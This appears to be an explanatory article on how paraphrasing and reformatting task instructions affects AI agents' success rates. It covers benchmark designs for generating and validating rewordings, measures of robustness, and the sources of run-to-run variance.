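# How Rewording and Reformatting Instructions Changes the Success of AI Agents

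## The same task in different words

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. People use agents to change bookings, repair software, search the web and deal with customers, and they seldom phrase the same request the same way. One subscriber writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to argue that an agent that fails on such rephrasings can't be trusted with real users. Standard tests would not reveal the failure because they typically run each task once, in one fixed wording.

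The customer's text is the task instruction, the part of the input that states what the user wants. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes this text to the model along with descriptions of the available tools, carries out the model's tool calls, and feeds the results back. For "cancel my subscription", the agent might look up the account, read the company's cancellation policy, cancel the subscription and send a confirmation. One attempt from start to finish is a run. The same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on an identical instruction, so careful testers repeat each task. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the required end result.

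A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a grader, the program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a run that ends with a courteous goodbye to the subscriber fails if the account is still marked "active". The guide also notes that testing "an agent" always means testing the model and the scaffold together, so a failure on "end my plan" could come from either.

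### Four changes that leave the task alone

A three-word request can't be rearranged much, so suppose the customer writes a longer one: "Cancel my subscription and email me a confirmation. My account number is 4471." Researchers vary an instruction like this in four ways.

| Change | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "End my plan and email me a confirmation. My account number is 4471." |
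| Reordering | "My account number is 4471. Cancel my subscription and email me a confirmation." |
| New layout | The original sentences as a bulleted list, or in capitals |
| Added harmless detail | "I enjoyed the cooking shows. Cancel my subscription and email me a confirmation. My account number is 4471." |

Each version phrases the same task differently. A successful run always ends with account 4471 cancelled and a confirmation in the customer's inbox.

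*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tests scheduling, travel, support and shopping agents, defines a task as four parts, (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*): the description *d*, the starting state *S*₀ of the calendar or database, the set of tools *T*, and a check *v* that compares the starting state with the final one. The four changes in the table replace only *d*. A run succeeds if *v* accepts the final state, even if the agent calls the tools in a different order or writes a different reply.

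A reworded task must keep the information the agent needs as well as the same check. If the customer leaves out the account number, *v* still passes only if account 4471 is closed, but the agent may have no way of knowing which account to close. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models handle altered exam-style questions, counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. The criterion also works for agents, with "end result" in place of "answer". A paraphrase is a meaning-preserving change that uses other words or sentence structures.

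Whether an edit preserves the task depends on the setting. "End my plan" is a faithful paraphrase only if the company sells nothing else that a customer might call a plan. Adding a seemingly irrelevant remark like "I'm moving house next month" might make a reasonable clerk wonder whether the cancellation should wait until then. Reordering is safe for facts such as an account number but riskier for actions, since a customer who asks for the confirmation before the cancellation may be asking for something odd.

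### Changes to the task and to its surroundings

If the account number is left out again and the customer holds two subscriptions, the agent should ask which one to cancel. An agent that picks the intended one without asking is merely lucky. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test in which some requests deliberately fit two pending steps without specifying either. The agent should ask before carrying out anything, and any booking counts as an error. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, includes a similar check on whether the agent asks a clarifying question or guesses. Contradictory requests, such as "cancel my subscription and renew it for a year", also have no correct end result until the customer chooses.

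Benchmark designers sometimes create these gaps by accident. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails because the instructions were incomplete. If success falls after an edit that removes or muddles information, the drop is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

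Some edits are hard to classify as either a rewording or a change to the task. Gupta counts mid-task corrections as meaning-preserving, such as when a user asks for one date and then switches to another. The final request is clear, but the agent must discard the first date, and a stricter tester could reasonably call that a harder task.

Other experiments keep the customer's wording the same and change the tools or data the agent works with. The cancellation tool might time out, return half a record, or require a field named "customer_ref" instead of "account_id". Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how agents cope with tool failures, format changes in the environment, and paraphrased instructions. A change in how dates are written counts as a change of phrasing if a user writes "tomorrow" instead of a calendar date, but as a change in the environment if a tool starts returning dates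 in another format.

Robustness studies have more often changed the system around an agent than the user's instruction. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026), which rewords household tasks for agents built on small models, lists eight earlier robustness studies. Six altered the system, for instance its prompt template or its set of actions, and only two altered the user's request.

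### Early findings from single questions

Much of the concern about wording predates today's agents and comes from studies of models that answered one question at a time. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone, the figure that later studies cite most often.

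They took 53 tasks, all multiple-choice or classification, and gave the models a prompt made of an instruction, a few worked examples and a new item to answer. The instruction, the examples and their order stayed fixed. Only the format varied: capital or small letters in labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, and the style of numbering for the options. For each task they sampled ten plausible formats and computed the spread,

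spread = (accuracy under the best format) − (accuracy under the worst format).

The 76-point spread came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. On one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a short passage, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. These cases were extreme; the median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it can grow but not shrink as testers add formats, and it overstates what a user should expect to lose from one unlucky choice.

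The result was troubling because nobody could predict which formats would work. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction along the chain about a third of the time, as it would if the three were shuffled at random. A good format for one model also did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommended reporting a range of results across formats. In a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, summarised in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrases could also change how models ranked.

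These results come from old models, short answers and prompts with worked examples. Continuing a pattern of "Passage" and "Answer" fields is a rather different task from acting on a plain request with a set of tools. Researchers also disagree about how far the early figures apply to newer models, even on single questions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that GPT-4o's scores still differed by 45.6 points between the best and worst of 30 characters used to separate worked examples. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured an average spread of 76 points for Phi-4 and about 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B on the same seven sets of questions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to graders that reject correct answers in an unexpected form.

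Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions modestly lowered newer models' scores. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5's, at its minimum reasoning setting, by 5.7. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

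### Why several steps could matter

Rewording that has a small effect on single answers could have a large one on an agent's work. Suppose the agent takes "end my plan" to mean "move me to the free tier". It calls the tool that changes tiers, reads back a record that now shows the free tier, and writes a confirmation to match. Each later step is sensible given the initial misreading, but the subscription is still open. Some early actions, such as a refund or a deletion, also can't be undone. Anthropic observes that because agents change things as they go, "mistakes can propagate and compound", and Kim and colleagues make the same point about misread instructions. Both statements are arguments about how agents work, not measurements.

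The same loop of acting and reading gives the agent chances to work out what a request means that a model answering one question doesn't get. The agent might search the account for a "plan", find only one product, labeled "subscription", and conclude that the customer means that one. Or it might try the wrong tool, receive an error, and reread the request.

Suppose a phrasing gives the agent a 2% chance of a misreading at each step, independently, and any uncorrected misreading spoils the run. Without correction, misreadings spoil 2% of single-step runs and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of ten-step runs. If the agent repairs a share *r* of the affected ten-step runs, the loss falls to 18% × (1 − *r*), so it has to repair roughly nine in ten to match the single-step loss. These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but the loss depends on how often a phrasing misleads the agent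 and how often the agent recovers, which only experiments can measure.

Agents can recover from some kinds of trouble. When Gupta made tools fail on purpose, agents with a simple scaffold, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents with a second scaffold, which adds a step of self-criticism after failures, recovered from 35 of 52. But an agent can see that a tool has timed out, whereas it usually gets no sign that it has misread a request, because the tool that moves the customer to the free tier still reports success.

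That difference may explain a result that Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. Most of the models they tested handled tool failures well, but sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied widely. Gupta reports that faults reduced success more than changed instructions did, but used only 20 tasks and two older models, so it is still unclear which problem reduces success more. Recovery rates for broken tools also don't show whether an agent will notice that it has misunderstood the customer. Testing that requires running the same agent on "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", with the same account, tools and grader, and comparing the success rates.

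## Rewriting an instruction without changing the task

A tester can write a rewording such as "end my plan" by hand, but a benchmark with a hundred tasks and five phrasings of each needs five hundred rewrites. Most research teams therefore have a language model write the variants. The teams differ in how much freedom they give the model and how carefully they check its rewrites.

### Free rewriting at a chosen strength

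Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton asked GPT-4o for five rewrites of each original instruction, all with exactly the same meaning. They wrote separate directions for four strengths of rewriting. They raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.7 at the mild level to 0.9 at the strong and naturalistic levels.

| Level | What the rewriting model changes |
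|---|---|
| Mild | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice, small changes of structure |
| Medium | Order of the information, sentence structure, perspective, mixed styles |
| Strong | The whole request becomes conversational, may leave some information implicit, and may take on a persona |
| Naturalistic | Typos, abbreviations, stray capitals, sentence fragments, casual punctuation |

The main results come from the naturalistic level, which imitates someone typing in a hurry. The strong level allows "implicit information", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the meaning stay identical, because the agent must infer something the original stated outright.

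The team generated the rewrites once per benchmark and gave every agent the same text. In the customer-service tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the team told it to keep the style of the rewritten opening request in its later messages. At the strong level, it uses contractions and fillers such as "um".

The team screened the rewrites by removing stray formatting and discarding any shorter than ten characters. They describe no other check, so whether a rewrite is equivalent to the original depends on GPT-4o following its prompt, which requires it to keep all the original information.

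This method takes little effort, works with almost any benchmark and produces messages that look like real ones. It is less useful for explaining a failure, because one naturalistic variant may contain a typo, a fragment and an abbreviation. The tests also don't fully separate the instruction from its surroundings. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the team's test of environment changes also lowercases the question and adds "please" and "thank you".

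### A grid of action words and object words

ALFWorld is a simulated house described in text, where an agent opens drawers, picks up objects and puts them elsewhere. Its instructions come from just 12 templates, two for each of six kinds of chore. Kim, Song and colleagues used this regularity to build ALFWorld-Para, which varies the action wording and the object names separately. The table shows their examples for "put a book in sidetable".

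| Part changed | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Added word | directly put a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Synonym | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Coordination | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Subordination | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Action | Embedded request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
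| Action | Permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Object | Added word | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Object | Synonym | put a novel in the end table |

The nine action types and two object types make 11 single changes. Pairing every action type with every object type adds 9 × 2 = 18 combined changes, for 29 in all. Applying all 29 to 226 distinct instructions yields 226 × 29 = 6,554 variants.

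Gemini 3 Flash first reworded the templates, which had blanks for the objects, and then, in a separate prompt, proposed alternative names for each object. Another prompt screened both sets, and a program inserted the accepted names into the accepted templates. To avoid errors unrelated to paraphrase, such as "a apple" or "two knife", the model supplied each name in four forms (bare, with "a", with "the", and plural), and the template specified which one to use.

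Most of the rules in the prompts keep the rewriting model from changing the task. "Heat" may become "warm" but not "microwave", because the original names no appliance. "In" may not become "near", and "apple" may not become "fruit", which is too broad. The model may not produce "May I put a book in the sidetable?", because the speaker would then be offering to do the chore.

A tester can use this grid to tell whether an agent has trouble with the verb or the noun. The method needs templates, though, and the team notes that it doesn't work on benchmarks with free-form instructions, such as the shopping benchmark WebShop. The grid also gives every type equal weight, regardless of how often people use it. Ten of the 29 types replace the object names with synonyms, so about a third of the overall score depends on renamed objects, though people in real households may rename things more or less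 often.

### Rules tied to an end state

Gupta started instead from metamorphic testing, a software-testing method suited to programs whose correct output is hard to specify in advance. The tester states how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on applying the method to language models, gives the simplest such rule, that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. With text, it is hard to decide what counts as unchanged, because two acceptable answers can differ in wording.

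Gupta's end-state check, *v*, avoids that difficulty. An "action metamorphic relation" is a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ turns a task description *d* into a reworded one, and ψ specifies how the two final states should relate. In most cases ψ requires no difference, so the relation is

*v*(*S*_f, *S*₀) = *v*(*S*′_f, *S*₀),

where *S*_f and *S*′_f are the final states after the original and the reworded instruction, and *S*₀ is again the starting state. Taken literally, the equation also holds when both runs fail, so the share of successful runs is more informative than the share of matching pairs.

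One of Gupta's sample tasks is "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The database has two flights for that route and date, priced at 500 and 300. The run succeeds only if Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one.

Gupta lists nine kinds of change:

- synonyms, paraphrase, and active or passive voice;
- reordered constraints, and split or merged instructions;
- irrelevant details and mid-task corrections;
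- different date formats and relative dates such as "tomorrow".

A level ε controls how many types of change are applied to an instruction. At ε = 0.1, the experiments used synonyms, date formats and reordering. At ε = 0.2, they added irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases, so a drop in success at that level can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone.

The end-state check assesses only the agent's work, not the quality of the rewrite. If the rewriting model dropped the word "cheapest", an agent that booked the expensive flight would fail despite following the instruction it received. Gupta reports no separate review of the rewrites. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a validation study in which the quality of such rewriting rules varied substantially across languages and edge cases, and concludes that testers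 need to validate the rules.

### Separating what a request contains from how it sounds

Coding benchmarks typically give the agent a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These reports tend to be long and formal, whereas the messages people type to a coding agent are brief and casual. A tester who turns a report into a chat message changes both the style and the amount of information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks in which style and amount of information can be changed separately.

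The study began with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used coding benchmarks. GPT-5.4 classified each task as a bug fix or a feature request. After a cleaning step removed headings left over from GitHub's forms, the model sorted the text into information fields without rewriting it. Bug fixes have five fields: the problem (P), the desired behaviour (D), the steps to reproduce the fault (R), the software environment (E) and anything else (A). Feature requests have three: the requested feature (P), the motivation (M) and anything else (A).

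GPT-5.4 then reworded each field. The target style came from 718 requests that real developers had typed to coding agents. Of these requests, 87% were casual and about half were commands. The model was told to prefer casual, confident commands without "I" or "we", and to leave code, error messages and file paths unchanged. A program can then assemble any combination of fields.

Only the reworded bug report with all five fields (PDREA) preserves the full meaning of the original, so comparing the two isolates the effect of style. Comparing PD with P, both in the casual style, isolates the value of stating the desired behaviour. A request with only P is graded the same way but may leave out something the agent needs. In SWE-bench Pro, the description includes a list of requirements that the hidden tests check. If the sorting step places one of them under desired behaviour, the P version omits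 it.

This design works only for tasks that contain every field, which cut the pool to 403. For 101 of these, the original description lacked only the environment details. The team took these details from the task's software container and added them to the original description too, so that both versions had the same information. Quality control removed another 22 tasks, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. These 381 tasks were somewhat harder than the ones left out.

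### Checking that the meaning survived

Two people independently reviewed 100 sampled cases for each stage of the RealSWE pipeline and settled disagreements by discussion. They scored sorting and rewording on a three-point scale, where 1 meant a critical failure. A different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then scored all 403 candidates on the same scale.

| Stage | Agreement between the two annotators | Result against their joint verdict |
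|---|---|---|
| Bug fix or feature request | 88% | 95% correctly classified |
| Removing form headings | 95–96% | 1% lost important user text, 2% kept substantial form text |
| Sorting text into fields | 92.7% | Model judge matched humans 97% of the time |
| Rewording | 95% on information, 94% on intent | Model judge matched humans 99% of the time |

All 22 removals came from the sorting stage. Neither the judge nor the human reviewers, who checked a sample of 100, found a critical failure in the rewording. However, zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of critical failures of up to about 3%.

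The 99% figure is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because when nearly every rewrite is good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people almost all the time. The human reviewers found a minor loss or addition of information in only one of the 100 rewrites, and the judge missed it. The judge also marked down one rewrite that the reviewers considered perfect. Kim, Gwon and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, and on rewording it is only 0.75. The judge did better at spotting badly sorted text, catching four of the five critical failures in the sample.

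A rewrite can also fail by changing too little. RealSWE checked for this by showing reviewers the text before and after rewording, without labels, and asking which version was closer to the target style. Reviewers chose the reworded version 82% of the time for casual language and 97% for commands. They mostly saw no difference for avoiding "I" and "we", so RealSWE tests that part of the style only weakly.

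For ALFWorld-Para, three annotators judged 328 pairs, 5% of the set, covering all 29 types. A majority accepted 324 of them (98.8%). The researchers then re-examined the 39 pairs on which the annotators had disagreed and concluded that 319 of the 328 (97.3%) were sound. The annotators were colleagues from the research group, but they judged the pairs before any agent had run and did not know which answer would favour the benchmark.

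The nine rejected pairs all involved replaced words, and the examples given are object names, such as "saucepan" for a pot and "wipe" for a cloth. The 2.7% average over all types therefore understates the fault rate for renamed objects. If the sample followed the proportions of the full set, about 113 of the 328 pairs had objects renamed with synonyms, and nine faults among those would be about 8%. Even if agents failed every faulty variant, this would explain only about eight percentage points of lost success, and most of the agents lost far more than that on renamed objects.

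The researchers kept the nine, which included genuine but archaic synonyms such as "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, to test understanding of rare words. This is a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't measure how well an agent copes with ordinary speech.

Some teams combine automatic filters. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, had Claude Opus 5 write ten candidate rewrites for each of five variant types on 40 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, which saw only the original and the candidate, judged whether they matched. Candidates also had to reach a minimum similarity score, computed by turning both sentences into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. Using a different model as judge makes it less likely that the writer and judge will miss the same errors.

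A similarity score can detect a rewrite that changes the subject, but it is unreliable for detecting small differences in meaning. The dissertation *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples that show why. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning while leaving every other word in place.

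### Where equivalence becomes doubtful

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a stricter test than judging whether two sentences seem to mean the same thing. The original instruction and its variant must have exactly the same correct solutions. A variant that is looser than the original fails this test because some of its correct solutions would be wrong for the original.

In one of the Princeton examples, a customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle and "would like to depart after 11 AM". A strong rewrite says "Prefer not to leave super early, so after 11 works." Suppose there is a cheap flight at 10:15 and a more expensive one at 12:40. The later flight suits both versions. The earlier one misses the original preference, but an agent could defend it under the rewrite, since 10:15 isn't super early. If no flight leaves between nine and eleven, the same bookings satisfy both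 versions. Whether two requests are equivalent can therefore depend on which flights are in the database, which someone comparing only the sentences can't see.

Another rewrite of the same request makes the opposite mistake, turning a preference into a rule with "Nothing before 11 AM please". It also describes the customer's three bags as "with me", whereas the original specified checked bags.

A GAIA-style example from the same team passes the two-way test but is still faulty. The original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One naturalistic rewrite begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and continues with a question about Paris. The correct answer is unchanged and no needed information is missing, so the rewrite also satisfies the criterion that Romanou and colleagues use for exam-style questions. But the rewriting model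 has done two of the agent's steps, finding the country and naming its capital. A sound equivalence test must rule out added help as well as lost information. The rubric that RealSWE's reviewers used does this, since a rewrite gets full marks only if it adds no claim relevant to the task.

Any current model can locate the Eiffel Tower, so the help hardly matters on this question. It could matter a lot on GAIA's harder questions, which take six or more steps. The rewriting model could also fill in a step incorrectly, and the agent would start from a false premise.

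"Is the book in the sidetable yet?" could be a parent's request to a child, or a question from someone who is checking on progress and wants a yes or no. ALFWorld agents can only choose actions, so they cannot answer, and the only useful response is to do the chore. An office assistant that can both talk and act could reasonably reply "No" and stop. The 97.3% approval rate does not show how people would interpret the question, because annotators were instructed to accept pairs that differed in "question form" as long as the object, place, handling and count stayed the same.

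Whether calling a book a "novel" preserves the task depends on what else is in the house. Wahle gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are close to equivalent when the listener knows which animal the speaker means. "Put a novel in the end table" likewise preserves the task if the house contains books and no separate objects labelled "novel". The annotators could check this against a list of every object, but the agent knows only what it has seen so far. A book on the dining table might be the novel, or an object labelled "novel" might be in an unopened drawer. Kim, Song and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and treat it as part of what they are testing. The rewording therefore preserves the task for someone who knows everything in the house, but makes it harder for an agent that is still exploring.

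Some names that the team's prompts allow are doubtful even with the full list. The prompts allow "tumbler" for a mug, although the house may also contain a cup, which fits the word at least as well. They forbid "red apple" because the simulation doesn't specify colour, but they allow "granny smith" even though the simulation doesn't specify variety either.

Similarly, Gupta's relative dates, such as "tomorrow", can replace calendar dates only if the agent has today's date. None of the four scheduling tools returns it, so the scaffold has to supply it.

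### How faulty variants distort the result

A faulty variant can make an agent look more fragile than it is, or less. Let *q* be the share of variants that are faulty. The success rate over the whole set is then

measured rate = (1 − *q*) × (rate on faithful variants) + *q* × (rate on faulty variants).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the original instructions and 76% of faithful paraphrases, a real drop of four percentage points. If one variant in ten omits something the agent needs, and the agent succeeds on only 20% of those, the measured rate is 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 20 = 70.4%, and the apparent drop is 9.6 points. If that tenth instead contains hints that raise success to 96%, the measured rate is 78%, and the apparent drop is only two points. With such hints in a fifth of the variants, the apparent drop is zero. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any benchmark.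 A set of variants with both faults can produce a believable average by accident.

RealSWE shows how easily the effect of missing information can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. For bug fixes, rewording the full report left the average success rate unchanged, but replacing it with a casual request that kept only the problem, or the problem and a little context, lowered the rate by about nine percentage points. A tester who compared only the original reports with the short casual requests could easily have blamed the drop on the casual style.

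Added hints are harder to notice because they don't cause failures. A tester who reads only the transcripts of failed runs will find the rewrite that left out the account number but not the one that named Paris. Reviewers also need to read a sample of variants from successful runs and check each for information that the original did not give the agent. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* stores the judge's verdict and the similarity score with every candidate. Other researchers can use such records to remove disputed variants and recalculate the drop.

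## Measuring the effect and separating it from chance

Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of a benchmark's original instructions and 70% of the paraphrases. Researchers can express that drop in several ways, and the choice affects how fragile the agent looks. Chance also affects the scores, so the agent would probably not score exactly 75% again on a second run of the original instructions.

### Five measures of one change

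Let Acc₀ be the success rate on the original wording and Acc_para the success rate on the paraphrases. Three common measures use only these two numbers. Rabanser and colleagues use the prompt robustness ratio, the last one in the table.

| Measure | Formula | From 75% to 70% | From 22% to 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point drop | Acc₀ − Acc_para | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative drop | (Acc₀ − Acc_para) / Acc₀ | 6.7% | 22.7% |
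| Prompt robustness ratio | min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1) | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Both agents fail five more requests in every hundred, which is the change a company handling those requests would notice. The ratio makes the second agent look much more fragile because it had fewer successes to lose. The ratio also doesn't show how well an agent performs, since one that succeeds on 10% of tasks with either wording gets a perfect 1.

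Reports often confuse percentage points with relative change. Gupta describes a fall from 96.9% to 88.1% as "an 8.8% decline", but the drop is 8.8 percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms. The two measures nearly match when the starting rate is close to 100%, but for an agent that starts at 22%, "a 5% decline" could mean a drop of five points or about one.

Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements. If paraphrasing raises success from 70% to 77%, the uncapped ratio is 1.10 and the capped ratio is 1. The cap makes sense for a robustness score, since an agent can't be more than fully robust, but it removes gains due to chance while keeping losses due to chance.

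A fourth measure is the difference between the best and worst results across phrasings. Sclar and colleagues computed the same quantity, the spread, across formats. Romanou and colleagues report this range and the largest drop from the original to any variant in a group.

The fifth measure is the share of tasks whose outcome flips between success and failure. Suppose that, across 100 tasks, a paraphrase turns 15 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes. The success rate drops by only five points, but 25 tasks have flipped. With ten flips each way, the success rate would stay the same, and no measure based on the two averages would show the change.

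*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compared detailed and concise instructions for agents that operate software through its screen interface. Across 1,859 matched model-task pairs, agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference of less than one percentage point. However, the effect varied by model. The detailed instructions also contained extra guidance, so the study didn't test rewording alone.

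A flip can also mean a change in the agent's answer. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) counts one whenever the final answer differs from the agent's answer to the original question, whether or not either is correct. This measure detects changes from one wrong answer to another, which the success rate can't show, but it counts corrections and new mistakes as equally bad.

### Why identical instructions give different runs

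A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same instruction should lead to the same run. In practice it often doesn't, because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference like this can decide which one the model picks.

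On a shared server, the order of additions depends partly on other people's traffic, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch size affects how the software groups the additions. In an article quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes these changes in load as the main reason that nearly all model services are non-deterministic. Engineers can prevent the problem by making the calculations independent of batch size, but this slows the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its software. Testers who use a commercial service usually can't make that change. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models in their study don't let users adjust it.

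One different token can change an agent's whole run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two temperature-zero runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a coding task, which was to add a method to a class called Paginator. The runs matched for 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first agent searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

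The agent's environment also adds variation. A website may respond slowly or return different results, and a simulated customer may phrase a reply differently. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also lists retry rules, time limits and the grader as sources. Repeating the original instruction captures the combined variation from all these sources.

### How much scores move

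Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation by running each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. With the wording unchanged, an agent's best and worst full passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean success | Lowest and highest of ten passes |
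|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% and 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% and 25.2% |

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on the nano-agent scaffold. A tester who does this to reduce noise may therefore be testing a much weaker agent.

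Results on individual tasks varied far more than the totals. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. By the study's estimates, it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so five identical attempts would give mixed outcomes on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the share was 27%. If a tester ran each task once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase, many of these agents' results would switch between success and failure even if the wording had no effect.

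Partial scores can vary just as widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a 28-point task on which one run earned 19 points and another earned none.

Rabanser and colleagues summarise this kind of variation as outcome consistency. For each task they compute (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. Even if each run has a 50% chance of success, the expected score is 0.2 rather than 0, because *p̂* varies by chance.

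### Tasks, phrasings and runs

To find out how much of the variation comes from wording, a tester has to separate three sources. Some tasks are harder than others, some phrasings of a task work better than others, and repeated runs of one phrasing differ. Take a single task with three phrasings on which the agent succeeds 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, and a success-or-failure outcome with average *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.21. That total splits exactly into two parts:

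- between phrasings, the variance of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.027;
- between runs of a phrasing, the average of 0.09, 0.21 and 0.25, which is 0.183.

Phrasing therefore accounts for only 13% of the variance in this task's outcomes, even though it changes the success rate by 40 percentage points. A factor that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect for a user who happens to choose the worst wording.

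If the tester runs each phrasing only once, the effect of phrasing can't be separated from run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in each model's results between questions and phrasings, and attribute up to half of it to phrasing. They describe the phrasing share as an upper bound because they ran each phrasing once. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had a similar problem in analysing 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold had repeated runs, so they could not distinguish an agent's particular trouble with a task from run-to-run variation.

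Adding the differences between tasks gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score. With *n* tasks, *m* phrasings of each and *r* runs of each phrasing,

Var(score) = σ²_task / *n* + σ²_phrasing / (*nm*) + σ²_run / (*nmr*).

More runs shrink only the last term, more phrasings shrink the last two, and more tasks shrink all three. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats items, prompt variants and replications as separate sources of random variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on models that rate language learners' answers, places the repeated runs inside each combination of response, prompt and model. The formula assumes each task has its own paraphrases, so good and bad ones average out over the benchmark. If the tester puts every instruction in capitals, the tasks share an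 effect, and adding more tasks will not average it out.

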